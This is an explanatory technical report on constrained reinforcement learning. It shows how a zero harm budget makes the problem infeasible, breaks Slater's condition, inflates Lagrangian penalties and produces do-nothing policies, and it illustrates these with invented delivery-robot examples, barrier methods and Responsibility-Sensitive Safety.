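# Zero harm budgets in constrained reinforcement learning: infeasibility, runaway penalties and do-nothing policies

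## Constrained Markov decision processes and the harm budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The agent tries to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the expected total of some cost within a limit. Operations researchers have long used the model for problems such as routing telephone calls, scheduling hospital admissions and planning the upkeep of roads and bridges. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the model has become a common way to specify safety requirements. Here the cost represents harm, and the limit is called a harm budget.

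Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot never to hurt anyone. The obvious way to express this in a CMDP is to set the harm budget to zero. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei started from much the same demand, that a robot working among people should never injure them, even while it is still learning. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for the problem. But when outcomes depend on chance, a zero budget may be impossible to meet, may drive the penalty in the usual algorithms up without limit, and may produce a robot that does nothing at all.

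### States, policies and costs

At each step, the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the robot, that would include its position, speed and battery charge, and where pedestrians are. The agent takes an action a and moves to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. Each step also gives a reward r, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. These elements make up an ordinary Markov decision process, and solving one means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

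The constrained version adds a cost c, a non-negative number that is positive when harm occurs. The designer decides what counts as harm. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of simulated robot tasks, attaches costs to touching a pillar, entering a marked hazard zone, knocking a fragile vase or breaking a speed limit.

Both numbers need adding up over time. The usual method is to discount, which means multiplying whatever happens t steps from now by γ to the power t, where γ is a number a little below one. For a policy π the two totals are

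J_r(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over every course that events might take under that policy. Ji and colleagues set γ to 0.99, and at that value a collision a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a collision now. With d for the harm budget, the problem is then:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Researchers can also state a safety constraint as a limit on the probability of a bad outcome, a limit on the cost at every step, or a requirement that no violation ever occur. In *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark of the same kind, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) describe the limit on expected total cost as the most widely adopted of these formulations. The theory uses discounted totals, but by convention they report costs as undiscounted sums over an episode, meaning one run of the task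 from start to finish. A budget in a benchmark table is therefore usually a limit on the undiscounted sum.

Because J_c is an average, a robot that does one unit of damage on every trip has the same expected cost per trip as one that does a hundred units on one trip in a hundred and none on the rest. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that the standard constraint can lead to riskier behaviour because it treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. A designer can reduce the problem by giving severe harms a larger cost, but has to know in advance how much larger.

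### The Lagrangian and dual ascent

An alternative to a harm budget is to subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Tomilin and colleagues point out that the designer then has to balance performance and safety. The penalty for a collision could be 5 units of reward or 5,000, and it is hard to tell what behaviour either number will produce until the robot has trained with it. With a budget, the designer states how much harm is tolerable and the algorithm searches for the right penalty.

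The search works through a formula known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The new symbol λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative penalty per unit of harm. A policy loses λ for each unit of harm over the budget and gains λ for each unit under it. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the best policy is whichever would be best in an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward r − λc at each step. Existing algorithms for unconstrained problems can therefore do most of the computation. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021) build their method on this fact in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

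That leaves the question of which λ to use. Suppose we choose λ to make L as small as possible for each policy. If the policy breaks the budget, L falls without limit as λ increases. If the policy is within the budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r. The policy with the highest minimum value of L is therefore the best policy within the budget. Chen and colleagues add, following Eitan Altman's standard 1999 monograph, that when the numbers of states and actions are finite, one can also reverse the order by fixing λ first, finding the best policy for it, and then adjusting λ.

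Dual ascent is the rule for correcting it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a small positive step size. If measured harm exceeds the budget, λ goes up; if harm is below the budget, λ comes down, though never past zero. The rule appears in the same form in recent work such as *SafeDiSTL* (2026), on teams of agents, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". (Some authors speak of descent in λ. The difference is one of sign convention, and the rule is the same.)

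A fictional courier van illustrates the rule. The van can drive a long round, which delivers 100 parcels on 50 litres of fuel, or a short round, which delivers 80 parcels on 30 litres. Its owner allows an average of 40 litres a day. Let λ start at 0 and let η be 0.06. With no penalty, the long round is better. It uses 10 litres too many, so λ rises to 0.6. With that penalty included, the long round still scores higher, by 94 to 86, and λ rises to 1.2. Now the short round scores higher, by 92 to 88. It uses 10 litres less than the budget, so λ falls back to 0.6, and the van then alternates between the two rounds forever. It never uses exactly 40 litres in a day, but over time it averages 90 parcels a day on 40 litres, the best the budget allows.

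The owner could get the same result in expectation by tossing a coin each morning. Neither round alone makes full use of the fuel, which is why policies in a CMDP have to be able to randomize. The van example also shows why the proofs so often concern averages. Chen and colleagues' algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it has passed through, and they note that on some problems it never converges without this step.

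Training runs with neural networks also oscillate, though the causes are more complicated. Ji and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier λ to the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, with Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to keep each policy update within the constraint directly. With both methods, the cost oscillated around its limit during training, but PPO-Lagrangian had larger swings and spent more time far above and far below the limit. They start λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, and warn that both settings matter. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task, while a high learning rate worsens the oscillation.

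### Slater's condition

The convergence proofs need one more assumption, Slater's condition. It requires that some policy π̄ meet the constraint with room to spare:

J_c(π̄) < d for at least one policy π̄.

The van's short round is such a policy, with a margin of 10 litres. The assumption puts an upper limit on λ. In *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that the optimal λ is at most the difference in reward between the best policy within the budget and π̄, divided by the margin of π̄. (They state the constraint as a utility that has to reach a floor, which reverses the signs and changes nothing else.) For the van this limit is (90 − 80)/10 = 1, which is also the λ at which the two rounds tie at 90 each. At any higher λ the short round would score above 90 because of its unused litres, which cannot happen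 at the optimal λ.

Ding and colleagues use this ceiling to show that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, their algorithm's average shortfall in reward and average violation of the constraint are each at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of updates. Quadrupling the number of updates therefore halves both bounds.

Ding and colleagues call the condition mild because one usually knows of a policy that satisfies the constraint strictly, and Chen and colleagues say it holds trivially for many practical problems. This seems right for the problems they have in mind. A shop with a spending limit, for example, can stay below it by ordering less stock. But no policy can stay strictly below a harm budget of zero, because costs are never negative.

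### What budgets are for

A budget suits costs such as fuel, battery charge, money and gearbox wear, which an operator means to incur in moderation. Chen and colleagues test their algorithm on problems of this sort: a seller who stocks several products on a limited purchasing budget, and a service system that sends different classes of customer to pools of servers with limited capacity. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept positive budgets for costs like these and give the example of a robot that has to finish its mission before the battery runs out. They reject positive budgets for a robot that might collide with people because, in their view, no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and a positive budget misstates what the designer wants.

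Benchmarks nevertheless typically set a positive limit on cost per episode, often 25. Ji and colleagues use that limit for every constrained algorithm they test. Three years later, Tomilin and colleagues also count a policy as safe when its cost per episode stays below 25.

The results from *Safety-Gymnasium* illustrate the effect of that limit. In one task, a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. PPO, which ignores costs, earned a reward of 32.57 and incurred a cost of 58.91. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to 9.84, well inside the limit, but its reward fell to 14.57. TRPO-Lagrangian, a related method, earned a reward of 27.49 but slightly exceeded the limit, with a cost of 27.28. The tradeoff was better on the tasks with speed limits, where PPO-Lagrangian cut costs by 98% and reward by 45% compared with PPO.

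In these simulations, a cost may mean only that the car has entered a marked zone, so 25 is not a count of injuries. A common limit makes it possible to compare algorithms. Choosing the limit becomes a problem when a designer applies the same formalism to a robot on a real street and has to set d for collisions with people. A limit of 25 would be unacceptable there, and zero seems like the only decent choice.

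### A delivery robot with three choices

We can test that answer with a small example, invented for this report along with its numbers. A delivery robot makes one decision per trip. It can Wait, which earns nothing; go Slow, which earns an expected reward of 8; or go Fast, which earns 10. A collision with a person has a cost of 1, and at most one collision can happen per trip, so the expected cost per trip equals the probability of a collision. Discounting doesn't matter because there is only one decision.

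The example has two versions. In DOCK, the robot starts the trip parked in a loading bay, where waiting is harmless. In CROSSING, it is already standing in traffic when it has to decide, and waiting there carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision with a passing cyclist. Slow and Fast each carry the same risk in CROSSING as in DOCK.

| Action | Expected reward | Collision probability in DOCK | Collision probability in CROSSING |
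|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Slow | 8 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Fast | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A policy for this robot is a set of three probabilities, one for each action, that add up to one. For example, if the robot goes Slow on half its trips and Fast on the other half, its expected reward is 9 per trip and its expected cost is 0.0055, or 5.5 collisions per thousand trips, whichever version it is in.

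## Why a zero budget demands zero probability of harm

In DOCK, the expected cost of a policy is 0.001 times the probability of going Slow plus 0.01 times the probability of going Fast. Neither term can be negative, so the total is zero only if the robot never does either. Likewise, a policy in any CMDP meets a harm budget of zero only if the probability of harm is zero at every step, however far in the future.

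### The proof

The expected total cost is a sum over time:

J_c(π) = E[c₀] + γE[c₁] + γ²E[c₂] + …

Costs are never negative, so this sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means the average cost at each step is zero. A quantity that is never negative and averages zero must equal zero with probability one, since any chance of a positive value would raise the average. Harm therefore has probability zero at each step. The probability that harm ever occurs is at most the sum of these per-step probabilities, so it is also zero. Conversely, if harm has probability zero at every step, every term is zero and J_c = 0.

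Mathematicians say such a policy avoids harm almost surely, meaning with probability one. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) states the equivalence between a zero budget and zero probability of harm for a damage signal that is either 0 or 1 at each step. Wagner and colleagues use this equivalence to turn the requirement that a robot never enter an unsafe state into a CMDP that existing algorithms can work on.

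The proof fails if safe behaviour can earn credit through negative costs. The constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has a zero on its right-hand side, but an unsafe step has a cost slightly below 1 and a safe step has a small negative cost. Without discounting, the credits over an episode add up to δ, the probability of harm the designer will tolerate. A policy can therefore meet the constraint while being in unsafe states for an average of δ steps per episode.

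With a positive budget, the way the constraint is formulated affects which policies are allowed. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common formulations and notes that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number therefore limits the probability, but a limit on the probability doesn't limit the expected number in the same way, because the few episodes that go wrong may contain many unsafe steps. When the threshold is zero, all seven formulations allow the same policies, provided they count the same events as harm.

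### What no longer matters

Under a zero budget, discounting makes no difference to whether a possible collision is allowed. With γ at 0.99, a certain collision at step 500 adds only about 0.0066 to J_c, which fits within a budget of 0.01 but not a budget of zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, for a failure that can happen only once, limiting the discounted cost to δ is the same as requiring a weighted average of the survival probabilities at each step to be at least 1 − δ. The weights shrink over time but stay positive, so when δ is zero, the survival probability must be 1 at every step.

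Under a zero budget, the severity of a harm also makes no difference. If a designer assigns a cost of 0.01 to a scratch and 10,000 to a death, setting d = 0 forbids both absolutely. Deciding what counts as a cost therefore matters much more than deciding how large each cost should be.

The likelihood of the harm doesn't matter either, as long as it is above zero. A zero budget rules out Fast, which has a 1 in 100 chance of a collision, and it would also rule out an action with a one in a trillion chance. Computer scientists who verify probabilistic systems call questions of this kind qualitative, because the answer depends only on which outcomes are possible. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) points out that this makes the answers more robust to errors in the probabilities. If the risk of going Slow turned out to be 0.003 instead of 0.001, the permitted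 policies would be the same. One can draw the problem as a graph with an arrow for every possible transition, and *Faster Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Low Treewidth* (2013) describes the algorithms for such questions as discrete and combinatorial.

This robustness does not extend to changes between zero and a positive probability. If an engineer corrects a probability from 0 to 10⁻¹², the graph gains an arrow, which may leave no permitted policy.

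Randomizing can't help either. The courier van could choose between its two rounds at random and, on average, use exactly the fuel it was allowed. But a robot in DOCK that goes Slow on one trip in a million has an expected cost of one in a billion, which is still more than zero. The robot can randomize only among actions that are each safe.

Requiring zero probability of harm is a problem for neural network policies. In the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, the robot draws each action from a Gaussian distribution centred on the network's output, which gives every range of actions some probability. If any range of actions can cause harm in a state the robot might reach, the exact expected cost is positive, though perhaps far too small to measure. Wagner and colleagues trained every method with a budget of zero, and on the harder tasks none came close to perfect safety. They attribute this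 partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which probably matter much more than the tails of the Gaussian.

### No room to spare

No policy can have an expected cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails in every CMDP with a zero budget. It fails even in DOCK, where Wait is perfectly safe.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) defends the condition by arguing that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Wait would have a margin of 0.001 under a budget of 0.001, but it meets a budget of zero with no margin.

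Many theoretical results depend on that margin. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) assumes that some policy has room to spare when it proves strong duality, the property that lets an algorithm fix λ first and then look for the best policy. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024) uses ρ for the largest margin that any policy achieves, and notes that bounds on regret, the reward lost while learning, usually contain the factor 1/ρ. At ρ = 0 such a bound is infinite, so it doesn't limit regret at all. Ding and colleagues' ceiling on λ also becomes infinite, because the margin is its denominator.

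"Zero constraint violation" means staying within the given budget, whatever that budget is. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) achieves this by aiming for a slightly stricter budget, so that learning errors don't cause harm to exceed the real one. The tightening must be smaller than the Slater margin. When the real budget is zero, a stricter one would be negative, and no policy could meet it. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022), which studies learning from data generated by a different policy, proves that one cannot guarantee zero violation without Slater's condition.

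None of this proves that a particular algorithm will fail on a particular problem. It does mean that the usual guarantees no longer apply.

### The barrier function

One alternative to adding up harm and comparing the total with a budget is to add a barrier term to the reward, as *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) does. The term equals log(1 − D), where D is 1 when a step causes harm and 0 when it doesn't, so it is 0 for a harmless step and minus infinity for a harmful one.

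If harm has a reward of minus infinity, a policy with any positive probability of causing harm has an expected reward of minus infinity. A policy with no chance of harm keeps its ordinary expected reward, so the policy with the highest value is the best of the harmless ones, if there are any.

An infinite penalty poses a technical difficulty when a harm has probability zero, because zero times infinity is undefined. Castellano and colleagues avoid this by starting with a finite penalty λ for each harmful step and letting λ grow without limit. A harm with probability zero contributes nothing at any finite λ, so it contributes nothing in the limit. The barrier is thus the limit of the Lagrangian's reward, r − λc, as λ goes to infinity.

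The value of a policy then splits into two parts, its expected reward and its barrier value, and an agent can learn them separately. For each state s and action a, let B*(s, a) be 0 if some way of continuing after a avoids harm forever with probability one, and minus infinity otherwise. Castellano and colleagues show that B* satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard kind of equation that relates the value of an action to the values of whatever can follow it:

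B*(s, a) = E[log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B*(s′, a′)]

An action has a value of minus infinity if it may cause harm immediately, or if it may lead, however unlikely this is, to a state s′ in which every action already has that value. A robot moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian is in such a state, although it hasn't hit anyone yet. The equation takes a maximum because the robot needs only one good action in each state that might follow. The policies that meet a zero budget are exactly those that never choose an action with B* = −∞.

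To learn B*, the algorithm starts with 0 everywhere and samples transitions. When it observes harm, or a move into a state with no remaining actions, it changes the entry to minus infinity and never tries that action again. Castellano and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot moving around an obstacle in a square room, with 3,528 states and eight possible headings. The robot first spent two million episodes learning the barrier. It then learned to reach a goal using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, restricted to actions it had not ruled out. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000.

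The comparison favours the barrier method, because its robot had two million episodes of earlier experience, which included collisions. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that an agent without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

### The minimal damage budget

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, generalize the barrier to designers who will accept a certain number of harmful events in a single run but want certainty that there will never be more. They define k*(s, a) as the smallest number of such events that the agent must be allowed if it takes action a in state s and then acts as carefully as possible. An action has k* = 0 exactly when it has B* = 0. The number satisfies a recursion:

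k*(s, a) = max over s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 of [1_d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

Here 1_d is 1 if the move from s to s′ under a can cause harm, and 0 if it can't. The agent picks its next action to keep the number low, and we then assume the worst successor whose probability is greater than zero. Probabilities are not used in any other way.

Setting k to 0 everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side solves the recursion. The starting point matters because adding 1 to every entry of a solution gives another solution. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero leads to the right one.

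Suppose a robot is crossing a busy yard and its only action is to keep driving. At each step it has a 0.001 chance of bumping into someone and, independently, a 0.5 chance of leaving the yard. It takes two steps on average to leave, so the expected number of bumps, without discounting, is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002.

The robot may bump into someone and still be in the yard afterwards, so k* must be at least 1 + k*. No finite number satisfies this, and applying the recursion repeatedly gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, so k* is infinite. The chance of two or more bumps is about 2 in a million, and the chance of ten or more is about 2 in 10³⁰. The chance stays positive for any number of bumps, so no fixed limit is guaranteed to hold.

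| Situation and action | Expected harm | B* | k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOCK, Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CROSSING, Wait | 0.0002 | −∞ | 1 |
| Either, Slow | 0.001 | −∞ | 1 |
| Yard, drive on | 0.002 | −∞ | ∞ |
| Either, Fast | 0.01 | −∞ | 1 |

Going Fast has five times the expected harm of crossing the yard, but its k* is only 1 because a delivery trip can include at most one collision. A zero budget requires a k* of zero, and waiting in DOCK is the only action in the table that meets this requirement. No action in CROSSING does, because the least achievable harm there is 0.0002.

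### Learning which harms are possible

The recursion needs only a list of possible transitions, so an agent can learn k* without estimating any probability accurately, but it must see each possible transition at least once. Castellano and colleagues calculate how many samples this takes, assuming that every transition has a probability of either zero or at least μ.

The chance of missing a particular transition in N attempts is at most (1 − μ)^N, which is no more than e^(−μN). With |S| states and |A| actions, there are at most 2|S|²|A| transitions to look for (the 2 is there because each may happen with or without harm). The chance of missing any of them is therefore at most 2|S|²|A|e^(−μN). To keep that below δ, the agent needs

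N ≥ (1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each state-action pair, where log is the natural logarithm.

With 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.3. If the rarest transition has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 14,300 samples per pair. If that probability is 1 in a million, it needs about 14 million per pair, or 5.7 billion for all 400 pairs. The number of states matters much less, because having ten times as many would raise the logarithm only from 14.3 to 18.9.

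Castellano and colleagues say that the agent can learn k* with "very few samples". They compare this with learning a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best, which requires a number of samples that grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, this factor is 100 million, while the factor for k* is 1/μ. The claim is fair when the rarest transition has a chance of 1 in 1,000, but the advantage disappears for an accident that happens once in a billion attempts.

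The calculation also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state as often as it likes. A simulator allows this, but on a real street the agent would have to hurt people to learn which actions are unsafe. An action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm must be tried 1,000 times on average before it causes harm and is identified as unsafe. Unsafe actions are harder to find when the harm is delayed. *Learning to Act Safely* (Castellano et al.) bounds the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe action, and the bound grows with the number of steps that may pass before the damage appears.

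### Why testing cannot establish zero

The sample bound is useful only to someone who knows μ, and testing alone can't reveal it. Suppose a robot has taken an action n times without causing harm. If the true risk each time is p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so n harmless trials rule out, at 95% confidence, a risk greater than about 3/n. Even three million harmless trials leave open any risk up to about one in a million, and no finite number of trials brings that limit down to zero.

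A tester who made the robot wait 3,000 times in CROSSING would have a 55% chance of seeing no collision. Without a collision, the record would look the same as one from DOCK, even though a zero budget allows waiting in DOCK but not in CROSSING.

The barrier algorithm has the same limitation. It rules out an action the first time harm follows it, and Castellano and colleagues prove that it never rules out a safe action. But a 0 in the learned table can mean either that an action is safe or that it hasn't led to harm yet.

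To claim that a risk is exactly zero, a designer therefore needs an argument about how the world works. Waiting in DOCK is harmless because the example defines it that way. For a real loading bay, an engineer would have to point to safeguards such as a locked gate and a motor with its power cut, and leave events such as a lorry crashing through the wall out of the model. If the model included every imaginable accident, probably no action would have zero risk.

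## When no policy can meet a zero budget

If every action open to an agent carries some risk, no amount of training will bring its expected harm down to zero. The lowest expected harm that any policy can reach from the starting state is

d_min = min over π of J_c(π).

A harm budget d is feasible exactly when d ≥ d_min. If d is at least d_min, the policy that achieves d_min meets the budget. If d is lower, every policy exceeds it, because every policy has an expected harm of at least d_min. (This assumes finitely many states and actions. Otherwise there may be no lowest value. A robot that can creep along at any speed above zero, with a risk proportional to its speed, can get as close to zero harm as it likes without reaching it.)

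A zero budget is feasible in DOCK, where d_min is 0, but not in CROSSING, where d_min is 0.0002, the risk of waiting. A budget of exactly 0.0002 is feasible in CROSSING, but only a robot that always waits can meet it. Slater's condition holds only when the budget is above d_min.

### Where irreducible harm comes from

Noise with no upper limit can make a zero budget impossible to meet. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which a point on a line has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step, a controller chooses where to put the point, and then normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves it. The best choice is always the middle, but even from there the noise pushes the point out of bounds about 32% of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of leaving at least once is about 98%. Making the bounds six times wider would cut the failure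 rate to about 2 in a billion per step, but not to zero, because a normal distribution has no largest value.

It is easy to think a zero budget can be met when it can't. A 2021 paper on control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system inside a safe region, claimed to guarantee safety with probability one under random noise. Clark and Fan (2023) refuted the theorem in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*. Their counterexample is a particle that moves randomly along a line with no controller. It satisfies the theorem's condition for staying above zero, but it can still fall below zero. Several other papers had already relied on the theorem.

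So and colleagues also showed that perfect safety is sometimes possible under unbounded noise. In continuous time, a controller can keep a system inside its safe region if it pushes the system away from the boundary with a force that grows fast enough as the distance shrinks. Under noise of constant intensity, a force proportional to one over the distance works if the constant of proportionality is large enough. A force proportional to one over the square root of the distance grows too slowly, even though it also becomes infinite at the boundary. A robot can't use this solution because real motors have a maximum force.

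Other people are another source of harm that a robot can't eliminate. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car surrounded by others on a highway, any of which could swerve into it no matter what it does. In a CMDP, other people's behaviour becomes part of the transition probabilities. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) estimate those probabilities by watching how other agents move. They warn that a policy that never reaches an unsafe state may not exist, and for an autonomous taxi they suggest limiting the probability of a collision to 0.5%.

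Sensor error can make harm unavoidable even where a robot with perfect sensors would always have a safe option. Suppose a pallet falls in front of a robot that is moving too fast to stop. The robot has to swerve left or right, and a person is standing on one side, with either side equally likely. If the sensor mixes up the sides once in 10,000 times, the best policy is to trust it, and d_min is 0.0001. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, give the example of a car whose noisy camera puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at 0.8. Accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating has a 0.72 chance of causing one. When no policy is completely safe, they aim for one that is as safe as possible.

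The agent may also start in a state where B* is −∞ for every action, even though no harm has happened yet. Such a state lies outside the feasible set, which contains the states from which some policy can avoid harm forever. *Inevitable collision states* defines the robotics version as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows. A robot moving at 3 metres per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop. If a child steps out 2 metres ahead and the robot has no room to swerve, it will hit the child. At twice the speed it needs 9 metres, and *The region of inevitable collision* illustrates how the region grows with the square of the speed. If the starting state is random, d_min is positive even if only one start in a million falls in this region.

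Finally, some machines have no harmless default action. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air. It can circle while its controller plans, but only where it has enough room to turn. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) therefore checks whether a collision-free path continues indefinitely from the aircraft's current state. The robot in CROSSING can stop, but it has a similar problem because stopping there isn't safe.

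### How small risks add up

If an agent faces an independent risk p at each of T steps, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

A risk of 0.0001 per step gives about a 9.5% chance of at least one harmful event over 1,000 steps, and a risk of one in a million per trip gives about a 63% chance over a million trips.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and propose a target of one in a billion for autonomous cars. A million cars each driving an hour a day would drive 365 million hours a year. The expected number of fatal accidents in that time would be about 365 at the human rate and 0.37 at the target rate. Even at the target rate, the chance of at least one would be 31% in the first year and 97% over ten years. The improvement would save hundreds of lives a year, but the manufacturer still couldn't promise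 that nobody would die.

If the risk per step never falls below some positive number, harm is certain to happen eventually, even if the policy meets a small discounted budget. For example, when γ is 0.99, a cost of 1 with probability 0.0001 at every step gives a J_c of 0.0001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.01, which meets a budget of 0.01. Cosner and colleagues instead calculate the probability that a system leaves its safe region within a fixed number of steps. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) recommends the same approach for noise with infinite tails, because guaranteeing safety forever is so difficult.

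### Infeasible in the world or only in the model

An algorithm can only calculate d_min for a model, and a small change to the model can change whether d_min is zero. Suppose a robot has to stand half a metre from a busy cycle lane, and its position wobbles with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If the designer models the wobble with a normal distribution, the robot has about an 8 in 10²⁴ chance of entering the lane at each step. Because this chance is above zero, a zero budget is infeasible if the robot has no better option. If the designer instead assumes that the wobble never exceeds 20 centimetres, the same behaviour has zero risk and the budget is feasible.

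Testing can't show which model is right, because even a robot that had taken one step every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have moved that far. Both models are probably wrong about extreme events, since the robot's motors can't produce arbitrarily large wobbles, but a passer-by could push it into the lane. Whether a zero budget is feasible therefore depends on the part of the model for which the designer has the least evidence.

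*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that most research on safe control under uncertainty assumes disturbances with known bounds, which are uncommon in practice. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that normally distributed noise has no absolute bound. An engineer can choose a very wide bound, but a controller that always prepares for the worst case will be very cautious. Koopman, Osyk and Weast argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) that choosing a narrower bound that holds only with high probability "simply buries the problem".

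Removing all randomness has an even stronger effect. Jansen and colleagues note that every state is then either absolutely safe or unsafe. A designer could therefore make a zero budget feasible in CROSSING by assuming that cyclists always steer around the robot, but that assumption would not protect anyone on the street.

A proof of safety can still be useful if its assumptions are explicit. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) used a theorem prover to show that a broad class of control algorithms avoids collisions with stationary obstacles, even with limited errors in the sensors and motors. The proofs cover every possible run of the model, which testing could not do. But they hold only if the robot fits the model, and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification can't show whether a model is realistic.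 They propose monitors that check whether the robot fits the model while it is running.

### Finding out before training

A designer can check whether a budget is feasible by ignoring the reward and minimising harm alone. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with cost in place of reward. For each state s, let V(s) be the lowest expected total cost from that state onward. Then

V(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

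where c(s, a) is the expected cost of the step and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The value at the starting state is d_min. If the only question is whether d_min is zero, the designer can use k* instead, which doesn't require exact probabilities.

Jansen and colleagues do this sort of calculation before their agent starts to learn. For every state, they find the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve. Leaving out the reward makes this much easier. A full model of the taxi, for example, has to record which passengers it has already served, which doubles the number of states for each passenger. The harm calculation doesn't need this information. In their experiments, the models without it were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

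When the problem is too large for an exact calculation, the designer can train a policy to minimise harm and then measure the harm that remains. Suppose a trained policy causes 10 collisions in 50,000 simulated trips in CROSSING. This suggests that budgets comfortably above 0.0002 collisions per trip are feasible. It doesn't show that lower budgets are infeasible, because the algorithm may have missed a safer policy. To prove that no policy can meet a budget, the designer needs a calculation that covers every possible policy.

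It is worth checking that some policy can meet the harm budget before training with it. If none can, dual ascent makes the penalty multiplier λ rise without limit, and a designer who doesn't know why could waste a lot of time adjusting the learning rate.

If d_min is positive, the designer can try to change the robot's surroundings. A route that avoids busy roads might reduce d_min, and a separate lane might reduce it further. If d_min is still positive, the designer has to accept a positive budget or change what counts as harm. *Motion Safety with People* describes a similar choice for robots that share a workspace with people. Since nobody can guarantee that such a robot will never be in a collision, its designers can minimise the risk or guarantee a weaker kind of safety.

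### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known proposal of the second kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They would like to guarantee zero accidents but say this is impossible, because a car can end up surrounded by other vehicles on any highway with more than two lanes, and forbidding this "amounts to staying in the parking lot". *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that a car can't ensure absolute safety through its own behaviour alone.

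RSS replaces "no accident" with "no accident that the vehicle causes". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

1. Don't hit another car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Give way when necessary, even if you have the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is poor.
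5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another one.

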